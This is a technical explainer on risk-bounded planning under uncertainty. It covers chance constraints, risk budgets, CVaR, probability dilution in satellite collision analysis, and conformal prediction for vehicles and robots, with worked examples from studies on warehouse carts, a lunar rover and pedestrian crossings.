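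Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the test is necessary but not sufficient. An action that fails it cannot meet the limit, but an action that passes may not meet it either, so the planner has to check again. If the search can run to the end, the extra checks take time but don't make the plan less safe, because by then the planner has computed the risk of every branch it uses. A vehicle that has to act within a second may not be able to wait for the search to finish.

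*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of what can then go wrong. The risk limit is two thirds, and the search stops before exploring one of the states, whose risk it estimates as zero. The best policy found so far appears to have a risk of one quarter, which is within the limit. Its true risk is three quarters, because half of all runs fail beyond the unexplored state. These risks are far higher than an engineer would accept for a vehicle, but any search that counts unexplored states as safe will underestimate risk if it stops early.

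Chatterjee and colleagues' own planner instead assumes a risk of 100% at the start and lowers that figure as it finds runs that succeed. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, use a test that is sufficient instead of necessary, and that the planner can apply to each sequence of states separately. If every sequence that a policy can produce passes, the policy meets the limit. However, the test also rejects some good policies. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the average loss of reward was a few percent, and Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore every state. It found a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes. Vulcan requires a system that can observe its state exactly, so it does not replace RAO\* where sensors are poor.

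Another complaint, from Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, is that RAO\* does not always return the best policy and gives no bound on how far it falls short. Santana and colleagues, however, describe its policies as optimal among deterministic ones, which prescribe a single action for each belief. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that policies that choose between actions at random can do much better. If a profitable action has a risk of 2% and the limit is 1%, a robot that tosses a coin between that action and a safe one just meets the limit. Ayton and Williams still prefer deterministic policies because people find them easier to interpret and repeat. A random choice would also be hard to justify to the owner of a cart that the robot damaged.

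### Per step, per plan or per mission

Most systems plan a short way ahead and replan when they know more, rather than working out a policy for the whole mission. It then matters whether the 1% limit applies to each plan or to the whole mission. Suppose a robot makes fifty plans and carries each out to the end with an independent 1% chance of failure. Every plan meets its limit, but the chance of at least one failure across all fifty is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

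In receding-horizon planning, the robot carries out only the first step of each plan before replacing the rest, so fifty plans cover fifty steps. If each plan looks ten steps ahead and spreads its 1% risk allowance evenly, the robot takes a risk of 0.1% per step and 4.9% over the fifty steps. But nothing in risk allocation favors an even spread. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in the worst case, a planner that uses risk allocation can put the whole allowance on the first step every time. It takes the risk where this saves time immediately and leaves the caution for the other nine steps, which the next plan replaces before the robot carries them out.

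| A 1% limit on | Failure over 50 steps, risk spread evenly | Failure over 50 steps, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| each step | 39% | 39% |
| each ten-step plan | 4.9% | 39% |
| the whole mission | 1% | 1% |

Scaling the limit down does not fully solve the problem. If the mission limit is 1% over fifty steps, a ten-step plan's proportional share is 0.2%. If the system replans after every step and the first step of each plan uses the full 0.2%, the total risk can still reach 10%, ten times the mission limit. In general, the total can reach the mission limit multiplied by the number of steps in the planning horizon.

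Real planners may stay well below these figures. A plan that ignores future observations has to allow for all the uncertainty the vehicle would face if it made no more observations, but each new observation removes some of that uncertainty before the vehicle reaches the later steps. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) reports that the observed risk of planned trajectories is often much lower than the limit. This measurement is reassuring about a particular planner, but it does not guarantee that the risk will stay within the limit.

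A limit per plan is convenient because the planner needs no record of the past. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019) use one in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*. Their planner for cars runs RAO\* and measures execution risk from the car's current belief up to the horizon. Ayton and Williams warn that such a limit covers nothing beyond the horizon, so the system may later have no acceptable plan. Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) write in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* that researchers rarely examine the choice between a limit on each step and one on the whole horizon, although it affects both safety and performance.

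### Carrying a mission limit forward

Mission limits are familiar in spaceflight. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators checked whether each craft's probability of landing safely was above a threshold to decide whether to correct its course. Ono and colleagues give the thresholds as 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

The *Risk Budget* planner of Huang, Huang and colleagues tracks how much risk a constantly replanning vehicle may still take. The budget starts at ρ₀ and grows by δ at each step, so the total risk over T steps cannot exceed ρ₀ + δT. An operator who accepts a 1% risk for one delivery sets ρ₀ to 1% and δ to zero. To limit accidents per million steps instead, the operator sets ρ₀ to zero and δ to a millionth of the acceptable probability. At each step, the planner finds the best plan that fits the budget, carries out the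 first action and subtracts that action's risk from the budget.

It also subtracts the risk of an emergency stop after that action. If the next observation is bad and no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle stops, and the risk of that stop has already been subtracted. The proof assumes that a stationary vehicle is safe, which is more plausible in a freight yard than on a motorway. In a simple driving simulation, the planner met its risk bound without being much more cautious than necessary, while the alternatives were either more cautious or broke the bound. ISEE AI, the company behind the planner, also ran it on a heavy lorry.

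Plain subtraction slightly overstates the risk, because a vehicle can fail at a later step only if it survived the earlier ones. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) instead uses the negative logarithms of probabilities, which turn a product into a sum. At a limit of 1% the difference is negligible. More seriously, the budget does not depend on what the camera shows. With 1% left at the blind corner, the cart would again not turn after a clear view. To get the full benefit of its camera, it would need a budget of 1.1% after a clear view and zero after seeing a pallet.

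Joint chance-constrained dynamic programming, which Ono and colleagues developed for space missions, needs no running account. It requires a system that knows its own state exactly. The planner starts at the last time step and works backwards, storing for every possible state the control with the lowest expected cost, including a charge λ for each step in a failure state. With the stored controls it then computes the risk from each state:

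Rₖ(x) = Iₖ(x) + E[Rₖ₊₁(x′)]

Iₖ(x) is 1 if x is a failure state at step k and 0 otherwise, and x′ is the state that follows. If the risk from the starting state is above Δ, the planner raises λ and computes the table again; if the risk is below Δ, it lowers λ. The search usually takes 10 to 30 rounds. The craft then looks up its control in the finished table, which even a slow onboard computer can do. Since λ never changes during the mission, the craft doesn't need to subtract anything.

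This recursion omits the factor 1 − r(b), so R is only an upper limit on the probability of failure, as with Boole's inequality. The size of the table is a bigger obstacle. The Mars simulations had four million states at each time step, and every extra quantity the planner must track multiplies that number.

### A solar-powered rover with random faults

*Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) compares this kind of table with a planner that replans on the way. The simulated rover is at Cabeus Crater, near the Moon's south pole, where the low sun leaves some ground in permanent shadow. It has to visit up to five places of scientific interest, two of them dark throughout, in a fixed order. It must also reach a safe haven within 82 hours, with enough sunlight and charge to hibernate.

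Faults stop the rover at random, on average once every 5 km. Each fault delays the rover by ten hours, which may represent the time the software needs to recover or human operators need to step in. The delay may be harmless in sunlight, but in the dark it can drain the battery or make the rover miss its last chance to recharge. The map has cells 240 m wide, and on level ground the rover has a 4.7% chance of a fault each time it moves to the next cell.

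An ordinary planner, which ignored faults, produced a route that took 53.4 hours. The risk of losing the rover on that route peaked at 23%, near the first dark stop. With risk limited to 2% at every point, the new planner chose a route that was half a kilometre longer and took 55.9 hours, with a peak risk of 1.7%.

To save computing time, the planner doesn't build the whole tree. It follows the fault-free route in detail and cuts off each branch where a fault occurs. For those branches it uses a recovery policy, computed beforehand, that gives the rover the best chance of reaching safety from any state. The risk of a route is then the risk to a rover that drives it until the first fault and then heads for safety. The search also runs backwards from the goal, so the planner has already computed the risk of the later steps when it adds an earlier one.

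After a real fault, though, the rover first looks for a new route to the remaining stops, again with a limit of 2%, and follows the recovery policy only if it finds none. The limit therefore applies to each plan separately. The calculation for the first route assumed that the rover would retreat after the first fault, so it does not strictly cover a rover that carries on exploring. Lamarre and colleagues tested the complete procedure in 10,000 simulated missions, each with its own random faults.

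| Method | Missions lost | Mean science reward (at most about 5) | Time to first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning after each fault | 1.5% | 2.77 | 31 minutes |
| Dynamic programming | 0.8% | 2.79 | 2 hours |

Both methods met the limit. With that many trials, the gap between 1.5% and 2% is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the renewed allowance did no harm here, though the result could be worse on another route. The dynamic programme was safer and earned slightly more, so it is the better choice for this mission if two hours of computing are acceptable. Its table had to record how many stops the rover had made and needed 6.9 million states, compared with 1.2 million for the recovery policy. It was also more cautious than the limit required, partly because it rounds time and energy pessimistically to fit them into the table.

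In a longer scenario with a 5% limit, one simulated rover waited through six faults, made both stops and reached a safe haven. Another also had six faults and made both stops, but could no longer reach a safe haven.

### Between the time steps

Like the p-Sulu Planner, all these methods check the system only at the time steps, so a cart could clip the corner of a crate between checks. Even on a straight course beside a wall, the cart can swerve at random, touch the wall, and move away before the next check.

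Shorter steps reduce the problem but add constraints, and a planner that adds up the risks will count the same swerve several times. The margin grows modestly, from 3.09 standard deviations at each step when a 1% limit is divided equally among ten steps to 4.26 when it is divided among a thousand. The added computing time usually matters more than the larger margin.

Simple cases have an exact correction. If a robot starts at a known distance from a wall, drives parallel to it and drifts randomly and continuously, its chance of touching the wall at some moment is twice its chance of being past the wall's line at the end. This is the reflection principle, which holds because a robot that reaches the line is equally likely to finish on either side of it. Halving the risk allowed at the end of the stretch therefore keeps the risk over the whole stretch within the limit. For a limit of 0.1%,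 this raises the margin from 3.09 to 3.29 standard deviations. The rule fails if feedback pulls the robot back towards its path or the robot turns.

Another approach is to check whole stretches of movement. *RADIUS* (Liu, Adu and colleagues, 2023) computes in advance the set of positions a robot can reach while following each trajectory in a family. As the robot moves, the planner calculates an upper bound on the risk that an obstacle lies in its way, and accepts a trajectory only if this bound is within the user's limit. Because the bound overestimates the risk, the planner will sometimes reject a trajectory whose actual risk is within the limit.

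Lamarre and colleagues use a rougher approximation for the lunar rover. If a fault occurs in the first half of a move between two cells, the model leaves the rover in the cell it came from. If the fault occurs in the second half, the model puts the rover in the next cell. The model may therefore treat a rover that stalls 100 m into the shade as parked in the sun. A finer map would reduce this error, but halving the width of the cells would quadruple their number.

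## What if the assumed probabilities are wrong?

Every risk figure so far has come from a model. The cleaning robot's planner assumes that the wheels slip with a standard deviation of 2 cm per step and that the map shows the wall in the right place. If the planner allows a 0.1% chance of contact at the tenth step, it keeps the robot 21.6 cm from the wall. If the slip is really 3 cm, the chance of contact at that distance is 1.5%. If the slip is 2 cm but the wall is 10 cm closer than the map shows, the chance is 4.8%. The planner would still report 0.1% in both cases.

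*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is random variation, such as in how far the wheels slip in one step. Epistemic uncertainty is imperfect knowledge. The wall's position and the true standard deviation of the slip are both fixed, but the engineer may have either wrong. Over a thousand drives, the random slips average out, and the share of drives with a contact settles near the true probability. An error in the map doesn't average out, because it is the same on every drive. The engineer can remove that error with a tape measure, but measuring doesn't stop the wheels from slipping.

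### Giving up the bell curve

An engineer may know the mean and standard deviation of an error but not the shape of its distribution. Cantelli's inequality covers this case. Whatever the shape, the probability of ending up k or more standard deviations on the dangerous side of the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). To keep that probability down to δ, the planner needs a margin of

k = √((1 − δ)/δ)

standard deviations. For a limit of 1% this is 9.95, compared with 2.33 for a Gaussian distribution.

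| Risk limit | Gaussian margin | Margin for any shape | True risk at the Gaussian margin if the tails are heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 | 0.64% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 | 0.38% |

The last column uses a distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the Gaussian but more frequent large errors (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). Wrongly assuming a Gaussian does little harm at a limit of 1%, but at a limit of 0.01% it makes the true risk 38 times the limit. A few hundred test drives would hardly reveal the difference, since they contain very few errors that large.

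The any-shape margin cannot be smaller without more information, because one distribution reaches the bound. In that distribution, the error is 9.95 standard deviations towards the wall 1% of the time and a tenth of a standard deviation away from it the rest of the time. For the warehouse cart, whose standard deviation is 10 cm, that is an error of about a metre towards the wall on one drive in a hundred. Sensor noise doesn't produce such errors, but a wheel that occasionally locks might. An engineer who can rule them out may use a smaller margin. For example, if the distribution has a single peak, 6.6 standard deviations are enough for a 1% risk.

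With Cantelli margins, the cart could not even use its wide aisle. A metre of clearance is ten standard deviations, which guarantees only that the risk at each step is no more than 1/101. A single step in the aisle would therefore use up almost the whole 1% limit for the drive. Liu and colleagues also criticise methods that use only a distribution's moments (its mean, variance and similar summaries) as too cautious, because the bound has to hold for every distribution with the same moments.

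### Planning against a set of distributions

Cantelli's margin is the simplest case of a more general method. The engineer chooses an ambiguity set, a set of candidates for the true distribution, and the planner looks for a plan that satisfies the chance constraint under every one. Engineers call such a plan distributionally robust.

A moment-based ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance. If those two are right, the guarantee holds whatever the distribution's shape. But more data won't make the plan less cautious. Even if a million test drives let us estimate the mean and variance almost perfectly, the margin at a 1% risk limit would still be 9.95 standard deviations.

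A Wasserstein set does shrink as data accumulate. It contains every distribution within a certain distance of the recorded data, where distance measures the work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if probability were sand. In the version used below,

W(P, Q) = √(min E‖x − y‖²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is how far each grain travels, E is the average over all the grains, and the minimum is over all ways of rearranging P into Q. Suppose the robot stayed at least 50 cm from the wall in every recorded drive, and the set has a radius of 5 cm. Moving 1% of the probability 50 cm to the wall gives a distance of √(0.01 × 50²) = 5 cm, which equals the radius. So no distribution in the set has more than a 1% chance of contact.

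Like the scenario approach, this method gives a statistical guarantee. With a stated confidence, the data were representative enough for the set of distributions to contain the true one, and if it does, the plan meets the risk limit. But the samples must come from the conditions in which the robot will operate. This is hard to ensure when the samples are the errors of a model that has learned to predict how people or traffic will behave.

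*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner of this kind for vehicles with nonlinear motion. The planner starts from recorded samples of the vehicle's initial state and the disturbances. It divides the region the samples cover into a few boxes, usually four, and places each box's share of the samples at the box's centre. It then uses the counts to calculate a radius around this very coarse distribution, large enough that the set of distributions within it contains the true one with the required confidence. It calculates a separate bound for the probability of landing outside all the boxes.

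The planner then grows a random tree of routes, using the vehicle's equations to move the few centre points forward at each step. This is quick, but each step can multiply the radius by the Lipschitz constant, the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. For a simulated tractor-trailer, the constant was 1.21 and the route took about 90 steps, so the radius could grow by a factor of 28 million, from a tenth of a millimetre to almost 3 km. The planner therefore picks a promising point partway along, simulates fresh samples up to it, learns a new and much smaller set there, and grows another tree from that point.

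Figueiredo and colleagues tested the planner on five simulated systems. The planner found a plan in every run, taking from 0.08 seconds for the easiest system to 55.5 seconds for the tractor-trailer. In 5,000 simulated trips per system, every vehicle reached its target without hitting an obstacle. Without the fresh starts, the planner solved none of the five problems. A competing method, which simulates 1,000 trajectories each time it extends the tree, was allowed two minutes per run. It succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs on three systems and in none on the other two.

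The simulated trips drew their disturbances from the same distribution as the data, so they test the calculation but not how well it would fit a real vehicle. The guarantee also requires each disturbance to be independent of the one before, which a steady crosswind would violate. The limit applies to each time step separately, not to the whole trip.

### How bad a failure is

Now suppose the probabilities are right, and a delivery robot can take either of two routes, each with a 1% chance of an accident. On the first, every accident is a scrape that costs €200. On the second, the robot has a 0.9% chance of the same scrape and a 0.1% chance of falling down a staircase, which costs €50,000. Both routes just meet a 1% limit, so the planner will take the second if it is a metre shorter.

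Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_s ds

The value at risk, VaR_s, is the cost that the robot exceeds with a probability of at most s. For the worst 1% of trips, the first route has a CVaR of €200. On the second route, 90% of those trips end in a scrape and 10% end on the stairs, so the CVaR is 0.9 × €200 + 0.1 × €50,000 = €5,180.

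The first route also has the lower expected cost, at €2 against €51.80. But suppose the only alternative to the staircase is a safe detour that always wastes €60 of time. A planner that minimises expected cost will risk the stairs to save €8.20 on average, whereas one that minimises CVaR will take the detour.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue for CVaR and its relatives by imagining an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner has to deposit enough money to cover the damage it might do. They propose six conditions for a sensible deposit:

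- A robot that costs less in every possible outcome needs no larger a deposit.
- A certain extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- If the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- Two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

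CVaR meets all six. Value at risk, which is the chance constraint in another form, fails the fourth. For example, suppose two robots each have an independent 0.8% chance of doing €10,000 of damage. At the 1% level, value at risk requires no deposit for either robot alone but €10,000 for the pair, because the chance of at least one accident is 1.6%. CVaR requires €8,000 for each robot alone and about €10,060 for the pair.

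Majumdar and Pavone also show how using value at risk can lead to choosing the wrong controller. In their example, two controllers each have three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first controller's costs are 1, 2 and 3, and the second's are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At a level of 30%, value at risk leaves out the third outcome, so the second controller ranks as better because 1.99 is less than 2.

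CVaR also offers some protection against wrong probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone point out that any measure satisfying the first four conditions equals the highest expected cost over some set of distributions. For CVaR at 1%, that set contains every distribution in which each outcome is at most 100 times as likely as in the model. On the staircase route, the worst of these distributions raises the chance of a fall from 0.1% to 10% and the chance of a scrape from 0.9% to 90%, which again gives €5,180. But an outcome with zero probability in the model has zero probability in every distribution in the set, so CVaR does not account for the toy on the floor.

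The case against CVaR is partly practical. Liu and colleagues note that it requires a computationally demanding integral over many dimensions, which planners usually approximate with samples. Of a thousand samples, only the worst ten determine the CVaR at 1%, and they lie in the part of the distribution that engineers know least about. If the chance of falling down the stairs were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the CVaR would nearly double.

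CVaR also requires someone to assign a cost to every outcome. Majumdar and Pavone require these costs to be in money, so someone has to put a monetary value on an injury. A chance constraint avoids this. If the planner counts every collision as 1 and everything else as 0, the CVaR at 1% is the probability of a collision divided by 1%, as long as that probability is no more than 1%. CVaR then adds nothing to a chance constraint, and Majumdar and Pavone agree that chance constraints suit such yes-or-no events.

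Limits on risk can also be inconsistent when the robot makes decisions in sequence. Suppose the average cost over the worst two thirds of outcomes must be no more than zero, with costs measured relative to the budget. The robot will reach one of two places with equal probability. From the first, its cost will be +2 with a probability of one third and −2 otherwise, so the worst two thirds average zero. From the second, the cost is always zero. The plan is therefore acceptable from both places. Before the robot sets out, however, the worst two thirds consist of the +2 outcomes and all the zeros, which average +0.5, so the planner rejects the plan. Majumdar and Pavone avoid this by applying the risk measure again at every step, to the cost of that step plus the risk of the next, but they admit that the resulting number is hard to interpret. Chance constraints can be inconsistent too. The cart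 at the blind corner faced a 1.1% risk after a clear view, although the overall risk of its policy was 1%.

### When worse data make a collision look less likely

A separate difficulty arises when the probabilities describe ignorance and the planner treats them as if they described chance. Satellite operators face this problem. Tracking data give the estimated distance, D, by which two objects will miss each other, with a standard deviation S that here is the same in both directions across their path. The objects collide if the true distance is less than their combined radius, R. When S is much larger than R, the computed probability of collision is about

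(R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²)

Suppose the combined radius is 10 m and the estimated miss distance is 200 m.

| Tracking uncertainty S | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 1 in 7 million |
| 141 m | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 km | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5 km | 1 in 500,000 |

Operators typically manoeuvre when the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000. When S is 40 m, they can be confident of a miss, and when it is 141 m, they would move the satellite. At 1 km they would do nothing, even though they know less than they did at the smaller values, an effect called probability dilution. As S grows, the bell curve first spreads out to cover the other object and then becomes so wide and flat that little of it lies over any small region. The collision probability is highest when S is D/√2.

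Balch and colleagues describe a case in which the falling probability would be correct. If two satellites are on a collision course and one has a faulty thruster that pushes it hard in a random direction, a more variable push does make a collision less likely. Recalculating the orbits with worse data, by contrast, does not change where the satellites will go.

At an uncertainty of 1 km, no measurement could trigger a manoeuvre. Even if the tracking data indicated a direct hit (D = 0), the computed probability would be 1 in 20,000.

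Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a failure region of limited size, so it can also arise outside orbit. A robot could compute a reassuringly low chance of hitting a post because it is unsure where the post stands. A planner that keeps the robot beyond a straight boundary, like the ones described earlier, avoids the problem because its margin always grows with the uncertainty. It counts everything past the side of an obstacle as a collision, which makes it more cautious but also prevents dilution.

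### False confidence and the replies to it

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is a symptom of a more general fault, which they call false confidence. When the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident of a miss, even if the satellites are about to collide. They prove that nearly every method that expresses the result of a measurement as a continuous probability distribution over an unknown fixed quantity has a similar problem. For any such method, there is a false statement to which it will almost always assign a probability close to 1.

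The proof starts with a region around the true value, so small that the method will nearly always give it very little probability. The statement "the value lies outside this region" is false, but it receives nearly all the probability because the probabilities of lying inside and outside must add up to one. Normally nobody would ask about a tiny region chosen to contain the true value. For satellites, however, the region that matters is a few metres wide while the uncertainty spans hundreds of metres, and in a collision the true value lies inside that region.

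Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. Balch and colleagues examined the collision probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ at which NASA's collision-avoidance team treated an approach as high risk. If a head-on collision were coming, the computed probability would exceed this threshold 91% of the time with an uncertainty of ten times the combined radius, and 65% of the time at twenty times. With an uncertainty above about 34 times the combined radius, the computed probability would never exceed the threshold.

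Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and manoeuvring if the two overlap, allowing for the satellites' size. If the ellipsoids extend four standard deviations from the estimated positions, operators would miss at most 0.227% of impending collisions, provided the tracking errors are Gaussian and the software estimates their size correctly. Worse data enlarge the ellipsoids, so greater uncertainty now leads to more caution. An overlap doesn't mean a collision is likely, and they recommend gathering more tracking data before manoeuvring if there is time.

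In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) accept the criticism of the usual calculation but see no need to give up probability-like summaries. The usual method converts a distribution for the satellites' relative position into one for distance. They work directly from how the measured distance would vary across repeated measurements. In their example, the combined radius is 2, the true distance is 1.99 and the measured distance is 5, with an uncertainty of 2.5. The usual method gives a collision probability of about 5%, while theirs gives 22% confidence in a collision. For satellites that will only just touch, their method gives more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of repeated measurements. They claim this reliability for statements about whether the distance lies in a given interval, which is all an operator needs here. It does not extend to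 every statement the theorem covers.

In the NASA team's reply, *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) agree that a diluted probability does not prove safety. If all we know about two cars is that they are in the same large car park, the probability that they are side by side is low, but only because we know so little about where they are. They still argue that when the data are poor, the default should be to leave the satellite alone, because a manoeuvre interrupts its work and a thruster may stick. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, add that a manoeuvre designed from poor data might not make the satellite any safer.

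To measure the burden of more caution, Hejduk and colleagues examined about 11,000 close approaches by twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018. They compared the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 with two alternatives. One applies the same threshold to the highest probability that any smaller uncertainty would give, which in the example above is 1 in 1,100 instead of 1 in 20,000. The other is a version of the ellipsoid test at 95% confidence.

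| Time of decision | Manoeuvres, usual probability | Manoeuvres, highest probability | Manoeuvres, ellipsoid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day before | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days before | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days before | 59 | 111 | 378 |

Six to ten times as many manoeuvres would heavily burden a scientific mission. Their other main argument, that operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, is weaker. Hejduk and Snow estimate that about 92% of the objects that could destroy a satellite in low orbit are untracked. Those objects limit how much safer any avoidance policy can make a satellite, but dodging a tracked object removes the same amount of risk however many untracked ones there are.

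Two of the same authors have since conceded much of the statistical point. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman show that the usual calculation assumes that, before any tracking, every miss distance and direction across an unlimited plane is equally likely. It therefore treats a collision as practically impossible from the start, so there is no reason to expect the computed probabilities to match how often collisions happen. They estimated that, one day ahead, the 1 in 10,000 threshold would catch an average of 71% of impending collisions with tracked objects for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi telescope.

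Morris and colleagues also consider a test in which a collision is presumed until the data make one implausible. It could catch 99.99% of impending collisions but would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. A looser setting that caught 90% would still do better than the present threshold did for any of the three satellites. They call for a study of how many extra manoeuvres such tests would need, and suggest that the extra manoeuvres may be worthwhile for large constellations of autonomous satellites.

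## Can learned predictions of people and traffic carry a guarantee?

A satellite stays in its orbit unless something pushes it, so its operator mainly needs to know where it is now. But a pedestrian may stop, turn back or break into a run, and no equation of motion covers such decisions. Cars and delivery robots therefore rely on predictors, usually neural networks, that have learned from recordings how people and vehicles tend to move.

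The simplest predictor takes the last few seconds of a pedestrian's track and returns a single position for each future time step, with no indication of how far off it may be. Others return a bell curve for each step, or several possible routes with a probability for each. A chance constraint that uses these figures directly may not hold at its stated probability, because they come from fitting a network to its training data, and nothing in the fitting ensures that a region labelled 95% will contain the pedestrian 95% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) checked two versions of a predictor for highway traffic and found that how often their regions contained the vehicles deviated from the 95% target. After a correction called conformal prediction, the regions contained the vehicles close to 95% of the time.

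### Measuring errors and drawing regions

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to build regions that contain the true outcome with a stated probability. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Its engineer keeps recordings of 99 pedestrians out of training to use as calibration data, runs the predictor on each one, measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 60 cm, the robot draws a circle of radius 60 cm around each new prediction and plans a path that stays outside it.

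If a new pedestrian behaves like the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 60 cm. In general, with n calibration errors and an allowed miss rate of δ, the radius C is the p-th smallest error, where

p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The "+ 1" is there because the new pedestrian also takes a place in the ranking. With 20 errors and a miss rate of 5%, the plain 95% point would be the 19th smallest error, and that circle would contain a new pedestrian only 19 times in 21, or 90.5% of the time. The formula picks the 20th smallest, which raises this to 95.2%.

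The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. Independent draws from the same crowd meet this condition. The argument does not require a bell curve or a good predictor. A poor predictor gives large circles, but they still contain the pedestrian as often as they should.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a receding-horizon planner on this idea. For a drive of T steps, they divide the risk limit equally, so that δ = Δ/T, and add up the risks with Boole's inequality. If there are several pedestrians, the error can be the largest one among them. The plan has to satisfy

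‖xₜ − ŷₜ‖ ≥ C + ε

at each step, where xₜ is the robot's planned position, ŷₜ is the pedestrian's predicted position and ε is the distance the robot should keep from the real person. They prove that

Pr(‖xₜ − yₜ‖ ≥ ε for every step t = 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − Δ

where yₜ is where the pedestrian actually is. The proof for a robot that replans uses only predictions one step ahead, because the robot never carries out the later steps of a plan. A drive contains T such predictions, each with a miss rate of Δ/T, so the limit covers the whole drive and not just each plan. The proof assumes that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step. It also assumes that the robot's movements do not change how the pedestrians behave.

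### A car at a simulated crossing

Lindemann and colleagues knew of no earlier planner that offered such a guarantee without assumptions about the predictor or the distribution of people's movements. They tested theirs in two simulations, each with a risk limit of 5%. One had three pedestrians and 20 time steps, with 2,000 recorded scenes for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The pedestrians stayed inside their regions at every step in 498 of the 500 test scenes, or 99.6%, well above the required 95%. Boole's inequality probably explains much of the gap, because errors at neighbouring steps are correlated. The average cost of the robot's path was 414 when the robot followed its first plan to the end and 367 when it replanned at each step.

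The other test used CARLA, a driving simulator, and put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians for 30 seconds. The planner looked five seconds ahead and replanned twice a second. In 100 runs, the car came too close to a pedestrian once. Lindemann and colleagues see this as confirming the theorem, but one failure in 100 is compatible with any true rate from almost zero to just over 5%.

The planner also differed from the one in the proof. The simulated car did not move exactly as the planner's model predicted, so the planner was allowed to break the distance constraint when it could not otherwise find a plan. The limit was divided over 30 steps, although the drive had 60, because there were only 1,500 calibration scenes. With 60 steps, the formula would have set each radius to the largest error in the calibration data.

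### How much data a strict limit needs

If p is larger than n, there is no p-th smallest error and the region has to be infinitely large. A finite region requires

n ≥ 1/δ − 1

A 5% limit divided equally over 20 steps allows a miss rate of 0.25% per step, so the engineer needs at least 399 calibration trajectories. A limit of one in a million over the same 20 steps requires about 20 million.

One way to reduce these numbers is to avoid dividing the limit. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) scales the errors in each calibration trajectory so that those far ahead don't always dominate, then uses the largest scaled error as the trajectory's score. One quantile of these scores sets the regions for all steps at once.

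| Risk limit over 20 steps | Trajectories needed, equal split | Trajectories needed, one score each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 399 | 19 |
| 1% | 1,999 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 19,999 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 19,999,999 | 999,999 |

These are minimums, and with the minimum the radius is the largest error in the calibration set, so it depends heavily on chance. The guarantee averages over all possible calibration sets, and some of them contain only unusually small errors. With 399 trajectories, there is a 14% chance that the true miss rate at a given step is more than twice the intended 0.25%. An engineer who wants to be 99% sure that the rate is no more than 0.25% needs 1,840 trajectories for that step.

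The trajectories also have to be separate cases. A car records many frames a minute, but consecutive frames show the same people doing nearly the same thing. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore takes only one planning decision from each recorded driving session in nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,300 hours of driving. Even if every minute counted as a separate case, 1,300 hours would supply about 78,000 cases. That is enough for a limit of about one in 3,900 with an equal split over 20 steps, or one in 78,000 with a single score. At one case a minute, 20 million cases would take 38 years of continuous driving.

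### Correct on average, wrong in one kind of scene

Suppose 4% of the scenes at a crossing include a child chasing a ball, and the predictor, trained on adults, is wrong in all of them. In the other 96% of scenes, its prediction regions miss 1% of the time. The overall miss rate is 4.96%, so the planner meets a 5% limit even though the regions never contain the child. More calibration data from the same crossing would not help, because the average miss rate already meets the limit.

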